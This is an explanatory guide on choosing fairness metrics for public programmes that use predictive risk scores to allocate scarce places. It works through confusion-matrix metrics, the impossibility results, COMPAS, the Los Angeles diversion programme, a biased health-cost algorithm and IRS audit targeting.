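# Choosing a fairness metric for a public programme that allocates scarce resources by predictive model

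## The score, the shortlist and the counts behind every fairness metric

A fairness metric is a statistic that an organisation computes separately for two or more groups of people, such as ethnic groups, and compares to judge whether a decision procedure treats the groups alike. Public agencies need these metrics because many of them use predictive models to decide who gets a scarce service or whom to check for fraud. A predictive model here is a formula that a computer fits to past records. It uses what the agency knows about a person today to calculate a score, usually an estimated probability that a particular event, called the target, will happen to that person within a stated time. The target might be a new jail booking within six months. Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness metrics, and in most real programmes many of them cannot be equal across groups at the same time.

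### From scores to a shortlist

The agency scores everyone who is eligible, ranks them from highest score to lowest, and selects the first k, where k is its capacity, the number of people it can serve or check.

Johnson County, Kansas, has a programme of this kind. Its mental health centre runs a crisis team that can approach 100 people a month. About 8,000 residents are eligible for outreach because they have been released from jail in the past three years and have a history of mental health needs. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that estimates each person's chance of a new jail booking within a year. In the last year of the validation data, 82 of the 100 people with the highest scores went back to jail, 4.8 times the rate in the population. The Los Angeles City Attorney's diversion programme,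 described in *Case Study* (Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues, 2020), has the same form, with 150 places.

Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, define an allocation as a function f that gives each person x a probability f(x) of receiving the resource. The average of f over the population must equal the capacity (k divided by the number of eligible people), and the aim is to maximise the expected number of recipients with the target outcome. They prove that when an agency uses all of a fixed capacity, this aim is the same as minimising prediction errors, whatever relative weight the agency gives to wrong selections and missed people. This is because each additional correct name on a list of fixed length removes both one wrong selection and one missed person. Efficiency can therefore be measured by a single number, the share of the k places that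 go to people with the target outcome.

That aim does not concern groups, and the shortlist can be very lopsided. Bachmat and Livni Navon simulate a model whose scores spread more widely in one group than in another, as can happen when an agency holds fuller records on the first group. More of the first group's members then get extreme scores, and when there are places for only 1% of the population, that group gets a large majority of them. This leaves fewer places for the other group, and measuring that loss takes four counts.

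### The four counts and the metrics built on them

Suppose the eligible population consists of two groups, A and B, with 1,000 people in each. The target outcome will occur for 200 people in group A and 100 in group B, and we call these people "in need". The base rate, the share of a group that is in need, is 20% in A and 10% in B. The agency has 150 places and takes 75 people from each group. In each group, 60% of the people taken turn out to be in need.

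Everyone now falls into one of four cells. "Positive" and "negative" refer to whether the agency selected the person, and "true" and "false" refer to whether that decision matched what later happened. None of these terms implies praise or blame.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP): selected, in need | 45 | 45 |
| False positives (FP): selected, not in need | 30 | 30 |
| False negatives (FN): not selected, in need | 155 | 55 |
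| True negatives (TN): not selected, not in need | 770 | 870 |
| Everyone in the group (N) | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The common group metrics for yes-or-no decisions are ratios of these counts. All are standard except the false positive share, which comes from the Los Angeles work of Rodolfa and colleagues, who define it as false positives divided by group size.

| Metric | Question | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
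| Selection rate | What share of the group gets a place? | (TP + FP) ÷ N | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Precision | Of those selected, what share is in need? | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 60% | 60% |
| False discovery rate | Of those selected, what share is not in need? | FP ÷ (TP + FP) | 40% | 40% |
| Recall | Of those in need, what share gets a place? | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 22.5% | 45% |
| False negative rate | Of those in need, what share goes without? | FN ÷ (TP + FN) | 77.5% | 55% |
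| False positive rate | Of those not in need, what share gets selected anyway? | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| False omission rate | Of those left out, what share is in need? | FN ÷ (FN + TN) | 16.8% | 5.9% |
| False positive share | Of the whole group, what share is wrongly selected? | FP ÷ N | 3% | 3% |

On a single shortlist, the groups have exactly equal values for four of these metrics and unequal values for the other four. A person in need in group A is half as likely to get a place as a person in need in group B, but an official who looked only at selection rates and precision would report that the programme treats the groups identically.

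Most of the confusion over these terms comes from their denominators. In group A, 30 people were wrongly selected. The false discovery rate is 40% because it divides them by the 75 people selected, while the false positive rate is 3.8% because it divides them by the 800 people not in need. Precision and the false discovery rate add up to 100%, as do recall and the false negative rate, so groups that are equal on one metric in a pair are also equal on the other.

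The research literature also has its own names for parity, meaning equality of a stated metric across groups. Equal selection rates are called "statistical parity" or "demographic parity", equal precision is "predictive parity", and equal recall is "equal opportunity". "Equalised odds", or "error rate balance", means that recall and the false positive rate are both equal. "Calibration" applies to the scores rather than the shortlist, and means that among people with the same score, the same share of each group has the target outcome. *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) uses a small table of scores to show that a calibrated model can still have unequal precision once someone applies a cut-off, because a larger share of one group's selected members may score near the top of the scale.

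The counts are not always observable. In an example from Garg and colleagues, a lender learns whether its borrowers repay but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can compute precision and little else. The Johnson County researchers, however, could test their model on past years for which they already knew who had returned to jail.

### An identity that ties the metrics together

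There are two ways to work out what share of a group is both selected and in need. One starts from the selected people and multiplies the selection rate by precision. The other starts from the people in need and multiplies the base rate by recall. Both give the same number, so

selection rate × precision = base rate × recall

and, after dividing by the base rate,

recall = selection rate × precision ÷ base rate.

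For group A this is 0.075 × 0.60 ÷ 0.20 = 0.225, and for group B it is 0.075 × 0.60 ÷ 0.10 = 0.45, as in the table. The identity involves no modelling assumption, so it holds for any shortlist, including one a caseworker writes by hand.

If the base rates differ, then selection rate, precision and recall cannot all be equal across the groups unless the programme reaches nobody in need. Garg and colleagues show that with equal selection rates and equal precision, the ratio of the two recalls must be the inverse of the ratio of the base rates. Group A has twice the base rate of group B, so it gets half the recall. If the agency wants equal recall and equal precision, it has to select in proportion to the base rates, which here means 100 people from A and 50 from B. Then 60 of the 200 people in need in A and 30 of the 100 in B get a place, a recall of 30% in each group. Equal selection rates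 with equal recall would require a model with a precision of 80% in A and 40% in B.

Equalising the false positive rate produces another split of places. Group A has 800 people not in need and group B has 900, so equal rates require slightly more wrong selections in B. If precision is also equal in the two groups, B gets more places.

| What the agency equalises | Places for A and B | Recall in A and B | False positive rate in A and B |
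|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 75 and 75 | 22.5% and 45% | 3.8% and 3.3% |
| Recall | 100 and 50 | 30% and 30% | 5.0% and 2.2% |
| False positive rate | about 71 and 79 | about 21% and 47% | about 3.5% in both |

Each of these shortlists reaches 90 of the 300 people in need, so they are equally efficient. This is partly because the example keeps precision at 60% however many people the agency takes from a group. On a real ranked list, precision usually falls as the agency goes further down, so moving places between groups can mean reaching fewer people in need.

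A more accurate model would not remove the conflict between equal selection rates and equal recall. Suppose everyone the model selected were in need. With 75 places for each group, the agency would reach 37.5% of those in need in group A and 75% in group B. To equalise recall, now at 50%, it would still have to select 100 people from group A and 50 from group B. As long as there are fewer places than people in need, the conflict comes from the base rates and the capacity.

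### COMPAS and the incompatibility results

The formal results grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score from the company Northpointe that courts in Broward County, Florida, used mainly in pretrial release decisions. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores with defendants' records over the following two years. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend had received a medium or high score, against 23% of white defendants, while 28% of Black reoffenders and 48% of white reoffenders had received a low one. Northpointe answered that the score was about equally precise for both groups, and ProPublica's own tables support this, showing precision of 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Northpointe also said the score served its customers, mainly judges, well; ProPublica replied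 that things look very different to defendants wrongly marked as future criminals. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found that the data set included 998 reoffenders whom a consistent two-year rule would have excluded. Removing them lowers the base rates from 51% to 43% for Black defendants and from 39% to 30% for white defendants, and lowers precision to 55% and 49% respectively. The central disagreement remains, because the false positive rates do not change and the false negative rates barely do.

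Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the findings of the two sides were connected. Write p for the base rate. In any group,

false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × recall.

The equation follows from the counts in a group of N people, of whom p × N are in need. The agency selects a share of those in need equal to recall, so there are recall × p × N true positives. For each true positive, the shortlist contains (1 − precision) ÷ precision false positives, or two for every three true positives at a precision of 60%. Dividing the false positives by the (1 − p) × N people not in need gives the false positive rate. In the worked example with equal recall, this rate is 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.30 = 5.0% for group A and 0.111 × 0.667 × 0.30 = 2.2% for group B.

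If two groups have equal precision but different base rates p, their false positive rates and recall cannot both be equal unless precision is 100%, which makes the false positive rate zero in every group. In Broward County the base rates differed and the shortlist contained some mistakes, so a score with equal precision was bound to produce unequal false positive rates, unequal recall, or both.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a cut-off. They showed that three conditions can all hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Calibration within groups requires that, in each group, a share v of the people with score v have the target outcome. Balance for the positive class requires that people with the outcome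 have the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class requires the same for people without it.

A short calculation shows why. Under calibration, a group's average score equals its base rate, p. If the average score is x among people with the outcome and y among people without it, then p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, which rearranges to (1 − p) × y = p × (1 − x). The balance conditions require both groups to have the same x and y. With base rates of 20% and 10%, y would have to equal both 0.25 × (1 − x) and 0.111 × (1 − x). This is possible only if x = 1 and y = 0, which means everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

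Equal selection rates are also generally incompatible with equal error rates when base rates differ. Garg and colleagues show that if recall and the false positive rate are each the same in both groups, the gap in selection rates equals the gap in base rates multiplied by the difference between recall and the false positive rate. The gap in selection rates is therefore zero only if the base rates match or if people with and without need are equally likely to get a place. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) also concludes that, with unequal base rates, only random selection achieves both. A lottery is a defensible way to allocate places, but it doesn't require a predictive model.

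Some pairs of metrics remain compatible. A shortlist can have equal recall and equal precision across groups if their false positive rates differ, as with the shortlist of 100 and 50 in the worked example. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) says "you can't have it all" when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

### How tightly the results bind

All of this concerns exact equality, which hardly any agency would demand. Using algebra and five real data sets, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found in *The Possibility of Fairness* that accepting a small margin of error admits many models that satisfy parity in false negative rates, false positive rates and precision together, even with a moderate difference in base rates. A smaller k can make such models easier to find. This is consistent with the approximate version of their theorem that Kleinberg and colleagues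 also proved. In that version, the data must approach perfect prediction or equal base rates as the permitted gaps shrink towards zero, but gaps of several percentage points leave room for imperfect prediction and unequal base rates.

The finding holds for a programme with few places, but it makes the outcome look somewhat better than it is. The shortlist of 100 and 50 has equal recall, equal precision and false positive rates less than three points apart, so it would pass a five-point tolerance on all three. Yet a person not in need is still more than twice as likely to be selected in group A as in group B, because a small difference in percentage points can be a large relative difference when the rates are low. Equal selection rates would lead to recall of 22.5% in one group and 45% in the other, a gap too large for a five-point tolerance to cover.

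Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, relate violations of Kleinberg and colleagues' three conditions to the model's error. They assume a score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. For such a score, a weighted sum of the violations equals the model's mean squared error (the average squared distance between the score and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1) multiplied by a difference in group shares. That difference is group A's share of people with the outcome minus its share of people without it. In the worked example, group A makes up 67% of those in need and 47% of the rest, so the multiplier is about 0.2. Elzayn and Goldin call the product the "total unfairness budget". An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one condition to another, whereas a more accurate model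 shrinks the total. This suggests improving the model before debating how to distribute the remaining unfairness. However, the total can be small even when individual violations are large, because violations in opposite directions cancel in the sum.

### Why the agency has to choose

None of these theorems ranks the metrics. Kleinberg and colleagues say they make no recommendation, and Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, describe the remaining choice as a philosophical problem as well as a mathematical one. Philosophers do argue for and against particular metrics. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that equal false positive rates are not a measure of fairness, which would defeat ProPublica's main complaint about COMPAS if the argument succeeds.

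The problem remains if an agency gives up the model, since the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues applies equally to people and algorithms that assign risk. It also remains if the agency leaves the ranked list alone, because a single cut-off for everyone still produces some selection rate and some recall in each group, and separate cut-offs would produce others. If the single cut-off happens to select 75 people from each group, the agency has accepted that someone in need in group A will have half the chance of being selected that someone in need in group B has, even if nobody discussed it. With unequal base rates and an imperfect model, some inequality will remain in any shortlist, and arithmetic alone cannot show which inequality is preferable. The agency has to choose the one it can justify, based on the purpose of the programme and what its mistakes do to people.

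## State the policy goal, the groups and the outcome to predict

Before comparing metrics, an agency should write down how selection affects a person, who is eligible, how many places there are, which outcome the model predicts, which groups the agency will compare, and what a more equitable result would mean for people's lives. In their workshop slides, *Determining Fairness Goals when Designing AI Systems*, Ghani, Rodolfa and Cheng (2023) put the goals first, then the actions the model will inform, then the data and the analysis. They advise agencies to aim for a fair system and fair outcomes rather than a fair model, and to ask "Compared to what?", because the usual alternative to a model is human decisions, which have their own errors.

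### The Los Angeles programme

The Los Angeles City Attorney's Office handles misdemeanours (minor crimes). Many people came back to it repeatedly, often with addictions or without a home, and the office concluded that ordinary prosecution neither deterred them nor dealt with their underlying problems. It created the Recidivism Reduction and Drug Diversion Unit (R2D2), which draws up an individual plan linking a person to social services and offers a more favourable outcome in court, such as diversion from prosecution, a conditional plea agreement or a stayed sentence.

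Misdemeanour cases leave very little time to prepare a plan because the interval between booking and resolution is short, caseloads are heavy, and some of the records are on paper. R2D2 therefore wanted to write plans in advance for the people most likely to return. A plan goes unused if the person doesn't return. Rodolfa and colleagues, who built the model with the office, say the project's goals are to use the unit's limited resources efficiently and to reduce existing disparities in criminal justice outcomes.

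| What to write down | Los Angeles |
|---|---|
| What selection brings | A service plan, used only if the person returns on a new case |
| Who is eligible | 415,614 people with more than one earlier misdemeanour case or jail booking |
| Capacity | 150 people |
| Target | At least one new jail booking or City Attorney case within six months |
| Groups | Race and ethnicity, which the office records in a single field |
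| More equitable result | Smaller disparities in criminal justice outcomes |

The eligibility rule already affects fairness. The office's records for 1995 to 2017 covered about 2.5 million cases but had no common identifier for each person, so the researchers matched names, birth dates, addresses and licence numbers to identify about 1.5 million people. They kept only those with more than one earlier contact, because the programme was meant for people who repeatedly enter the system and because this group was far more likely to return. Someone with a single earlier case who returns next month is therefore outside the programme, and metrics computed on the eligible population will not count that person as missed.

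Of the 415,614 eligible people, 18,374 (4.4%) had a new booking or case in the first half of 2017. A random list of 150 names would have included about seven of them. The model's list of 150 included 109 of them, a precision of 73%. The researchers had trained many kinds of model on past records, tested each on the six months that followed, and chosen one that performed well and stayed stable over time.

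Tests on historical records can make a model look better than it is, for example if a misdated entry puts information from the future into the training data. The researchers therefore made predictions for the second half of 2017 before they had any data for that period. The records, which arrived in 2018, showed that 104 of the 150 people (69%) had returned. The model clearly met the first goal. Precision for the whole list doesn't show whether it met the second, because it doesn't show which groups the 104 people came from or who returned without a plan.

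### Why a new case is a defensible target

The target determines who counts as "in need", so recall, precision and every other error metric depend on it. A new booking or case is a poor measure of crime, because many offences never lead to an arrest and police enforce the law more heavily in some communities than in others. Suppose people in two neighbourhoods commit the same number of offences, but police make twice as many arrests in one of them. The base rate of new cases will be about twice as high there, and a judge who read the score as a measure of criminality would punish people in that neighbourhood more harshly because of how it is policed.

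R2D2 instead uses the score to choose whom to prepare plans for. A plan takes effect only when the person faces a new case, so the unit has to anticipate any new case, whatever caused it. Someone arrested because police patrol their street heavily needs a plan as much as anyone. Selection is also meant to help the person, which limits the harm of a high score. Both arguments would fail if the office gave the same list to the police or to a court setting bail. Rodolfa and colleagues acknowledge this danger and say they worked with the organisations involved to prevent it.

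The target matches the programme closely but not perfectly. It includes new jail bookings, and a plan would go unused if the booking never became a City Attorney case. More importantly, the model predicts who will return, and those people may not be the ones who would benefit from a plan. The researchers assume that the extra attention helps people leave the criminal justice system. They want the office to test this assumption regularly, and to review the ethics of the whole project if it proves false.

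### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

A prediction target can look reasonable and still defeat a programme's purpose. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to find patients with complex illnesses and offer them extra care. They had its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict a patient's total medical costs, reasoning that sicker patients cost more.

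The algorithm was well calibrated for cost, so it would have passed a fairness check against cost. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, even though everyone in the sample had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to barriers such as transport and work, and to problems of trust and bias between patients and the health system. Removing race could not have solved the problem because the algorithm did not use it as an input.

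To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This benchmark is generous because the simulation uses illness that the hospital could observe only afterwards. In a second experiment, closer to what a developer could do, the researchers trained three models in the same way on the same patients and changed only the target.

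| Target | Black share of the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The models differ only moderately in how well they identify patients with high costs or illness, and a developer could defend any of them. But the Black share of the highest-risk group nearly doubles from the first model to the third, without any fairness adjustment. Doctors corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen patients at random within each band of scores.

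The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. That excess fell by 84%, to 7,758, when the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost. At the time of publication, they were working together on a better target for a future version.

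### The chance of an error or the amount owed

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used models since the 1970s to help choose which taxpayers to audit. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) tested what such models should predict. It used 71,900 audits from 2010 to 2014 of taxpayers chosen at random, so the data did not depend on whom the IRS already suspected. Each model could select 0.644% of taxpayers, or about 1.1 million audits a year. One model predicted the chance that someone had understated their tax by more than $200, and another predicted the amount understated. The paper also tested versions of the first model trained with fairness constraints across ten income groups.

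| What the model predicted | Revenue found | Audits that found no significant error | Cost to the IRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Chance of an error, trained for equal selection rates | $2.75 billion | 8.0% | $0.07 billion |
| Chance of an error, trained for equal recall | $0.69 billion | 12.4% | $0.15 billion |
| Amount owed | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |

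The model that predicted the chance of an error chose almost entirely people on lower-middle and middle incomes and nobody in the top fifth, although errors are most frequent and largest at the top. Black and colleagues suggest that errors on high incomes are harder to predict. For example, a model that predicts the chance of an error ranks a taxpayer with a 95% chance of a $300 error above one with a 60% chance of a $20,000 error, even though the expected amounts are $285 and $12,000. A model that predicts the amount reverses that order. Predicting the amount moved audits towards high incomes and more than tripled the revenue.

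The fairness constraints improved the distribution much less than changing the target did, and they reduced revenue. Part of that loss may come from imposing the constraints during training. They no longer held exactly once the researchers cut the list to 0.644%, and even the model trained for equal selection rates audited the income groups at different rates. An agency that set separate cut-offs on the final list might do better. Changing the target would also increase the number of people who go through an audit that finds nothing significant, from about 39,000 a year to about 262,000.

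The result also depends on how the agency defines capacity. The audits selected by predicting the amount cost $500 million, while Black and colleagues estimate that the IRS spends $125 million on average. Audits in the highest income group cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits, which the IRS conducts by post. When Black and colleagues fixed the budget in dollars and selected the best return per dollar, nearly all audits fell on lower-income taxpayers, whichever target they used. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) instead find higher returns at the top. Using internal IRS accounts and enforcement logs, they estimate that an extra dollar spent on auditing the top tenth of earners brings in more than $12, against $5 for people below the median. Black and colleagues used a simpler measure of cost, so their warning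 about returns on investment is less certain than their finding about the target.

### What the IRS changed

The later paper *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that the choice of target also affected racial disparities. The IRS does not record race, so the paper used estimates based on names and neighbourhoods. It found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low-income workers. In auditing them, the IRS looked for overclaimed credits rather than all underpaid tax. In simulations, a model that targeted overclaimed credits selected Black claimants more often than others, while choosing claimants with perfect knowledge of who had underpaid the most tax would have selected them less often.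 The largest underpayments came from claimants who hid business income, a group that was disproportionately not Black.

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency was considering "optimizing on broader tax issues rather than focusing on EITC overclaims", as LA Focus reported. In a letter to Congress that September, Werfel (2023) accepted the general findings and promised substantially fewer postal audits of refundable credits. The IRS had also changed how its risk score used information about where children live and was piloting two other selection methods.

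A year later, according to the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), the IRS had introduced a new risk score for these claims, but the subcommittee could not yet tell whether it would reduce the disparity. The subcommittee also traced part of the problem to pressure from Congress and government auditors over credit overpayments, which had influenced how IRS staff set the algorithm's priorities. The IRS has since had too few staff for its wider shift towards auditing high incomes. Audits collected $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025 as the agency lost thousands of auditors and other employees, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. Hood (2026), in *IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest*, reports that audits still focus overwhelmingly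 on those two groups.

### Choosing the groups

Black and colleagues compared taxpayers by income, and Elzayn and colleagues compared them by race. Each comparison revealed a problem that the other could have missed. Even among Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) claimants with similar amounts of underpaid tax, the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants. An agency therefore has to decide which differences between people matter to its goal.

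In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) divided the population differently in each of four programmes.

| Programme | Target | Capacity | Base rate | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County | Jail booking within a year | 500 people in four months | 12% | Race and ethnicity |
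| Housing inspections, San Jose | Violation within a year | 500 properties | 43% | Neighbourhoods with median income above or below $55,000 |
| Support for pupils, El Salvador | Not returning to school the next year | 10,000 pupils | 25% | Over-age pupils and others |
| Help for school fundraising projects, United States | Project not fully funded within four months | 1,000 projects in two months | 24% | Schools with high or lower poverty |

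In Johnson County, the researchers defined the groups by race because racial disparities are especially important in criminal justice. In San Jose, they defined the groups by income because the first models favoured properties in higher-income neighbourhoods. El Salvador's education ministry was worried about gender, urban-rural differences and over-age pupils, defined as those at least two standard deviations above their grade's average age. An initial analysis found large disparities for over-age pupils, and the study concentrated on them.

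The fundraising case used public data from the charity DonorsChoose, which was not a partner in the research. The researchers inferred the groups from the charity's aim of helping the neediest schools, and divided schools by whether 65% of their pupils qualify for free or reduced-price lunches. The case therefore illustrates a method but is not evidence of what an agency would choose.

Looking for the largest disparity first, as in El Salvador, directs attention to a serious problem, but it can find disparities only in the groups that someone thought to examine. The result also depends on how the groups are defined. In Johnson County the researchers sometimes compared white people with everyone else and sometimes compared white, Black and Hispanic people. The two-way comparison could show no disparity even if one of the smaller groups did badly and another did well. In San Jose the model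 ranks properties, some of which contain hundreds of homes, so treating properties equally may not be fair to tenants.

In Los Angeles, the second goal suggests comparing groups by race and ethnicity, since it concerns existing disparities in criminal justice. It does not specify whether the programme should try to reduce those disparities or only avoid making them worse.

### What a more equitable result would look like

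The worked example from the previous section shows how much this matters. Without the programme, the base rate of the outcome is 20% in group A and 10% in group B. Any division of the 150 places reaches 90 people in need. Suppose that a place always prevents the outcome.

| Aim | Places for A and B | Recall in A and B | Outcome rate afterwards in A and B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give both groups the same number of places | 75 and 75 | 22.5% and 45% | 15.5% and 5.5% | 2.8 |
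| Serve need equally | 100 and 50 | 30% and 30% | 14.0% and 7.0% | 2.0 |
| Narrow the existing gap | 120 and 30 | 36% and 18% | 12.8% and 8.2% | 1.6 |

The last row sets recall in proportion to the base rates, so a person in need in group A is twice as likely to get a place as one in group B. Rodolfa and colleagues offered the City Attorney both equal and proportional recall. They chose recall because the people the programme can fail are those who return without a plan. If plans work equally well for everyone, equal recall cuts each group's rate of return by the same proportion, so the relative gap stays the same. Proportional recall could, over time, equalise the groups' rates of return.

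The proportional version is easiest to justify if the gap partly reflects heavier policing or other past unfairness, which extra help would offset. The objection is that it gives two people who will both return next month different chances of help because of their race. An agency that wants to narrow a gap has to be willing to defend that difference openly.

In a punitive programme, the comparable aim is to spread a burden fairly, which can also mean several things. A tax authority could audit every income group at the same rate, or give honest taxpayers in every group the same chance of an audit. Black and colleagues examine a third possibility, that audit rates should never fall as income rises. They base it on "vertical equity", the principle that a policy should take proper account of relevant differences between people. Equal audit rates can impose unequal burdens, because an audit can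 freeze a refund that a low-income family needs for rent, while a wealthier family can wait for the money.

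## Work out who each kind of error harms, and derive the metric

Once an agency has stated its goal, it can derive a fairness metric from how its decisions affect people. Staff list what happens to a person in each of four cases (selected or not, with or without the target outcome) and decide which harm matters most to the goal. They then choose the metric that measures how often that harm occurs among the people who could suffer it.

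### A table of consequences

In their workshop for public agencies, Ghani and colleagues practise this step on a programme that chooses patients for diabetes screening.

| | Selected for screening | Not selected |
|---|---|---|
| Has diabetes | Patient: helped | Patient: harmed |
| Does not have diabetes | Patient: roughly neutral. Administrator: wasted money | Patient: neutral. Administrator: good |

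The fairness metric should come from what happens to the patient. An administrator reading this table who minds wasted tests much more than missed patients would compare groups by false positive rate, while someone who minds missed patients more would compare them by false negative rate. But the administrator's concern is the budget, and a programme can waste half its tests and still have equal false positive rates across groups. Overall precision already measures that waste.

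The same table for the Los Angeles diversion programme looks like this.

| | The office prepares a plan | The office prepares no plan |
|---|---|---|
| Person returns on a new case | Gets a plan for social services and the chance of a better outcome in court | Goes through the courts without that help |
| Person does not return | Notices nothing. Staff have wasted their time | Notices nothing |

Only one cell contains a serious harm to the person. Rodolfa and colleagues see little unfairness in false positives, because the unit acts on a plan only if the person comes back. They also considered whether being on a list of likely offenders could stigmatise people. That risk is reduced because the office does not tell people they are on the list, and it would prepare the same kind of plan for everyone if it had the time. A programme that approaches people directly, as the Johnson County crisis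 team does, would need to reassess the risk.

A wrong selection can still hurt somebody else, because when the list has a fixed length, giving a plan to someone who never returns leaves another person without one. The table already counts that person among those who returned without a plan, so a count of missed people includes the harm. The Los Angeles table therefore leads to metrics of omission, which count false negatives.

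### The Fairness Tree

The Fairness Tree is a flow chart for choosing among the several metrics of omission and their punitive counterparts. It comes from *Aequitas* (2018), which describes a toolkit for auditing models for bias. The toolkit's developers designed the tree with policymakers. The Los Angeles paper includes a version of it.

The agency first decides whether selection helps people or burdens them. If it helps, the harm lies in being left out, so the agency should count the people it wrongly missed. If it is a burden, the agency should count the people it wrongly selected. The agency then decides which people it most wants to protect and divides the count by their number.

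| Selection is | The agency is most concerned about | Metric to compare |
|---|---|---|
| A burden | Everyone in the group | False positive share |
| A burden | The people it selects | False discovery rate |
| A burden | People without the target outcome | False positive rate |
| Help | Everyone in the group | False negatives ÷ group size |
| Help | The people it leaves out | False omission rate |
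| Help | People with the target outcome | False negative rate |
| Help, but only for a small fraction of those in need | People with the target outcome | Recall |

The right denominator depends on whose risk the agency wants to measure. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of innocent people in jail, who can be counted as a share of all people in jail or of all innocent people. A prisoner might care about the first figure, while a resident worried about wrongful arrest might care about the second.

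In Los Angeles, the people selected receive help and the concern is with people who return, which points to the false negative rate. Because the office can serve only a small fraction of them, Rodolfa and colleagues use the complement, recall, which still works at that scale when some other omission metrics don't. They also interpret equal recall to mean that if the programme can't serve everyone in need, the people in need whom it does serve should at least mirror the whole population in need. In the worked example, that means reaching two people in need from group A for every one from group B.

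If officials don't know how to answer a question in the tree, *Fairness Tree*, Cheng's interactive pilot version, suggests following one branch to a metric, then going back to follow the other, and ranking the two results. This is sensible because people often find it easier to compare two concrete metrics than to answer an abstract question about whom they want to protect. Cheng intends the tool for officials, data scientists and community members whom the programme will affect.

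Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, offer another decision tree, the "Fairness Compass", which also lets a team document the reasons for each answer. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) works through that tree and objects that users need a prior view of fairness to answer its questions, and a basis for judging whether the tree itself is right. The objection applies equally to the Fairness Tree. The main moral decision is whom to protect, and a flow chart can prompt a team to make that decision but can't justify it. Ghani and colleagues accept this, describing their Fairness Tree as a starting point for a conversation.

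### From benefits to metrics

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, put numbers in the table of consequences. An agency using their framework makes four choices: how much each cell is worth to the person in it, which groups to compare, which people have an equal claim to the benefit, and what counts as a just distribution. As Wilms and Heitz restate the method, the metric for a group is an expected value, E[V | J = j, a]. V is the benefit to a person, a is the group, and J = j picks out the people with an equal claim. In plain terms:

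average benefit = sum of (benefit in each cell × number of people in it) ÷ number of people with a claim

The standard metrics follow from particular choices. In group A of the worked example, the agency selects 45 people in need and 30 who are not, and leaves out 155 people in need and 770 who are not.

For the selection rate, a place is worth 1 to anyone who gets it, going without is worth 0, and everyone has an equal claim:

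(1 × 45 + 1 × 30 + 0 × 155 + 0 × 770) ÷ 1,000 = 7.5%

For recall, the benefits are the same but only people in need have a claim:

(1 × 45 + 0 × 155) ÷ 200 = 22.5%

For precision, the benefit is 1 for a person in need and 0 for anyone else, and the comparison covers only the people selected:

(1 × 45 + 0 × 30) ÷ 75 = 60%

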